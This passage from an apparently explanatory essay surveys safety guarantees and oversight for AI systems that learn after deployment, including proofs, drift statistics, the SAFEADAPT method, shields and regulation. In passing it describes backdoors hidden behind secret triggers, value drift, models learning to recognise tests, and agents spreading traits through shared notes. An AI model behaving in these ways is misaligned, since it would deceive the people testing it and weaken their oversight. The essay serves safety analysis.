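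According to a second theorem, robustly safe networks have measure zero, so a randomly chosen setting of the weights would never be safe. The proof relies on the claim that a small change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. This may be true of a network that only just meets the required safety margin, but a network that exceeds the margin stays safe under any sufficiently small change, because the margin varies continuously with the weights. In the paper's supporting experiment, 0.372 per cent of 50,000 random policies (about 186) met the safety threshold, whereas a set of measure zero should have produced none.

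The paper is more convincing about rare failures. An average error rate can be misleading when someone searches for the errors, as KataGo's attackers did. Yao also describes how a designer could use cryptography to hide a harmful response behind a secret trigger that no feasible test would find. Testers who don't trust a system's designer therefore need more evidence than the system passing their tests.

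Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies a different problem: how much communication people and AI systems need before they agree, to within ε and with probability at least 1 − δ, on the expected value of some quantity for each of M tasks. In the paper's first version, N agents need at most on the order of

$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages, where D is the number of states a task can be in. That is a huge number for the plant, since D is 1.1 trillion. But this formula is an upper bound, so it shows how many messages are enough, not how many are necessary. The paper's lower bound is proportional to MN² log(1/ε) and doesn't involve D at all. With one person, one AI, one task, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the proof establishes a minimum of six bits.

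The lower bound also concerns specially constructed tasks, and it becomes exponential only if there are exponentially many tasks or agents. It is a good argument against trying to settle every human value with an AI one at a time. The bound doesn't cover whether anyone can verify a finished system, or whether a guarantee still holds after the system learns more.

### What learning in use adds

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has pointed out that learning online amounts to training and deploying a system repeatedly. Between updates, the system is as fixed as any frozen model, so every method for checking a frozen model still works. But testers have to apply it much more often, with less time for each check.

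Behdin and colleagues add that frozen systems also become unsafe when the world changes, as their frozen policies did when the hinge rusted. An owner who forbids learning therefore avoids one danger but accepts another. Which danger is worse depends on how fast the plant changes and how reliable the feedback is.

Learning after deployment creates some dangers that a changing world alone doesn't. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes how it could change an AI system's values. Developers choose training tasks carefully, but a system that learns on the job learns from whatever the job rewards. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI.

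A system may also change its values by thinking about them. If it notices that being helpful sometimes conflicts with being honest, it might decide that helpfulness always comes first. A chatbot without memory loses that conclusion when the conversation ends, but a learning system can keep it. If many copies share a memory, one copy's conclusion can spread to all of them. These are predictions, and the post expresses cautious optimism that better training of a model's character will make such changes less likely.

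As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so new learning can overwrite both. Some developers remove dangerous material from the data before training, and later learning can undo this precaution too. A frozen model can read only a limited amount of such material at once, while a model that keeps learning could study it for months.

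If a system keeps learning after deployment, tests done before release come to describe an earlier version of it. Testers could give a model an artificial memory before release, but it is hard to invent months of experience in which each event follows plausibly from the last. They could instead test the system at intervals during use, which costs more. The system may also learn from testing how to recognize tests. One precaution is to test a copy and then delete it, so that the working system never learns from the test.

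How serious this is depends on how far the updates can go and whether anyone can read them. Suppose the robot may keep at most 50 repair rules in plain English. The owner can read the rules, delete a bad one, or erase them all and return to the version that the inspector tested. If the robot instead adjusts all its weights every night without limit, it can drift arbitrarily far from that version, and nobody can tell what has changed by reading the weights. The forum post expresses the hope that companies won't release systems of the second kind to the public. It also warns that readable notes are easy to copy, so an agent could pass its personality to other agents without stealing any weights.

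### A thousand small risks

Suppose each update has a small, independent probability q of making the system unsafe. After 1,000 updates, the probability that at least one has done so is

$$1 - (1-q)^{1000}$$

| Risk per update | Risk over 1,000 updates |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.99% |

A company that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, reaches 1,000 updates in about seven months, while one that releases a new model every three months would take 250 years. If the risks aren't independent, the total risk may be lower than the table shows, but it can never exceed the sum of the individual risks. If tests catch 99 of every 100 bad updates, a risk of 1 in 1,000 per update falls to 1 in 100,000, and the total risk over 1,000 updates falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

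Gradual drift is harder to catch. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and each update reduces that share by a thousandth of its current value. After 1,000 updates, the model refuses only about 36 per cent. Testers would have to send well over 100,000 requests to each version to detect the effect of a single update reliably. If they compare each version only with the previous one, they may approve every update.

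The change is much easier to detect by comparing each new version with the one the inspector approved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on how far a system may drift from its tested state, with automatic retesting when it exceeds them. It also suggests logging what a system learns and keeping the parts responsible for safety separate from the parts that change. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. A drift limit also needs a good measure of distance, since two sets of weights can be numerically close and behave very differently.

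### Keeping every update inside a safe region

Someone can also guarantee in advance that no permitted update will break a safety rule. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, do this for small problems. They start with a trained policy that is already safe at one task, and then:

1. They list every state in which some action is unsafe, and note which actions there are safe.
2. They calculate a range for each weight such that the policy stays safe in all those states whatever values the weights take within their ranges. Together, the ranges form a box around the original weights.
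3. They train the policy on a new task. If an update pushes a weight out of its range, they move it back to the nearest permitted value.

For example, if a weight starts at 0.8 and must stay between 0.5 and 1.1, an update that would raise it to 1.3 raises it only to 1.1.

The second step needs a condition that a computer can check for the whole box at once. The policy assigns a probability to each action, and in use the agent takes the most probable one. Suppose a state has M safe actions. If their combined probability is more than

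$$\frac{M}{M+1}$$

then at least one of them has a probability above 1/(M + 1), and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. The agent must therefore choose a safe action. The program calculates the lowest value that this combined probability could have anywhere in the box, and makes the box as large as it can while staying above the threshold.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a four-by-four grid without falling through holes in the ice. They trained agents on one lake and then on another with the holes in different places. They compared their method with unrestricted training and with a standard method that only penalizes changes to important weights. These are the averages over ten runs:

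| Training on the second lake | Dangerous states on the first lake with a safe choice | Attempts on the first lake without a fall | Attempts on the first lake that reached the goal | Success on the second lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing weights | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Weights kept inside the box | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The figures for falls and for reaching the goal don't add up to 100 per cent because an agent can avoid the holes without ever getting across.

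In a second game, which involved collecting apples and avoiding poisoned ones, the restricted agent did as well on the new task as the unrestricted one. With larger lakes, the restricted agent remained perfectly safe on the first lake, but its performance on the second dropped modestly at the eight-by-eight size.

The result contradicts the general form of step 5, because the guarantee made beforehand still holds as the agent keeps learning. It also shows how safe weights can fill a region with nonzero volume, contrary to the reasoning behind Yao's measure-zero theorem.

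However, the guarantee covers only the first lake, so an agent can still fall through the ice on the second. The box may not contain a policy that does well at the new task. The method also requires a list of every dangerous state, and the plant has 1.1 trillion states in all. The bounds on a network's output become looser as the network gets larger, so the program may be able to certify only a tiny box.

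### Blocking actions and asking for help

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that are unsafe. The tank overflows whenever components 7 and 8 are both off, so when only one of them is off, a shield could require the robot to repair it. The rule involves only two of the 40 components, so an engineer can check all four combinations by hand. The rule applies however much the robot's weights change, and nobody has to compute the best policy for the plant.

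Such a guarantee covers only what the robot can control. If 7 and 8 both fail within the same hour, no repair rule can prevent the overflow. Shields also usually need a model of how actions affect the surroundings, and the model may be wrong. Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield doesn't make the policy itself safe and can hide that the agent has forgotten how to behave. The owner would discover this only when the shield failed, so it would be sensible to count how often the shield steps in.

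Both methods need someone to specify in advance which actions are dangerous. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell consider an agent that has to learn which actions are dangerous. Most learning algorithms with guarantees try every kind of action and recover from their mistakes, which doesn't work if a single mistake is irreparable. In the paper's model, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities over its lifetime. It can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times.

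Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, and the agent can apply an answer about one situation to similar ones, their algorithm asks for help less and less often and, over a long enough period, does almost as well as the mentor. The plant robot might ask before it first repairs each unfamiliar combination of failures, but handle familiar ones alone.

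This guarantee covers the learning process, including every policy the agent adopts during it. It depends on a mentor who is available, answers in time and knows what to do. A human engineer may meet these conditions at the plant, but not when the system's knowledge of the problem exceeds any person's.

### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators already approve some products together with their future changes. In December 2022 the US Congress authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. According to the FDA's guidance on devices that use AI, a plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though changes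 outside the plan may need one.

For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a test set before release. The maker would also have to keep that test set out of training and refresh it periodically, or the software might gradually become better at finding strokes in the test set than in other scans.

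The EU AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. But if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The Act also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs.

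Both rules allow an approval to cover more than one fixed version, contrary to the assumption behind step 5. They suit the stroke software because its maker can say beforehand what will change and how to measure the result. That is much harder for the provider of a general assistant that learns from whatever its users ask, because the changes depend on requests nobody has made yet.
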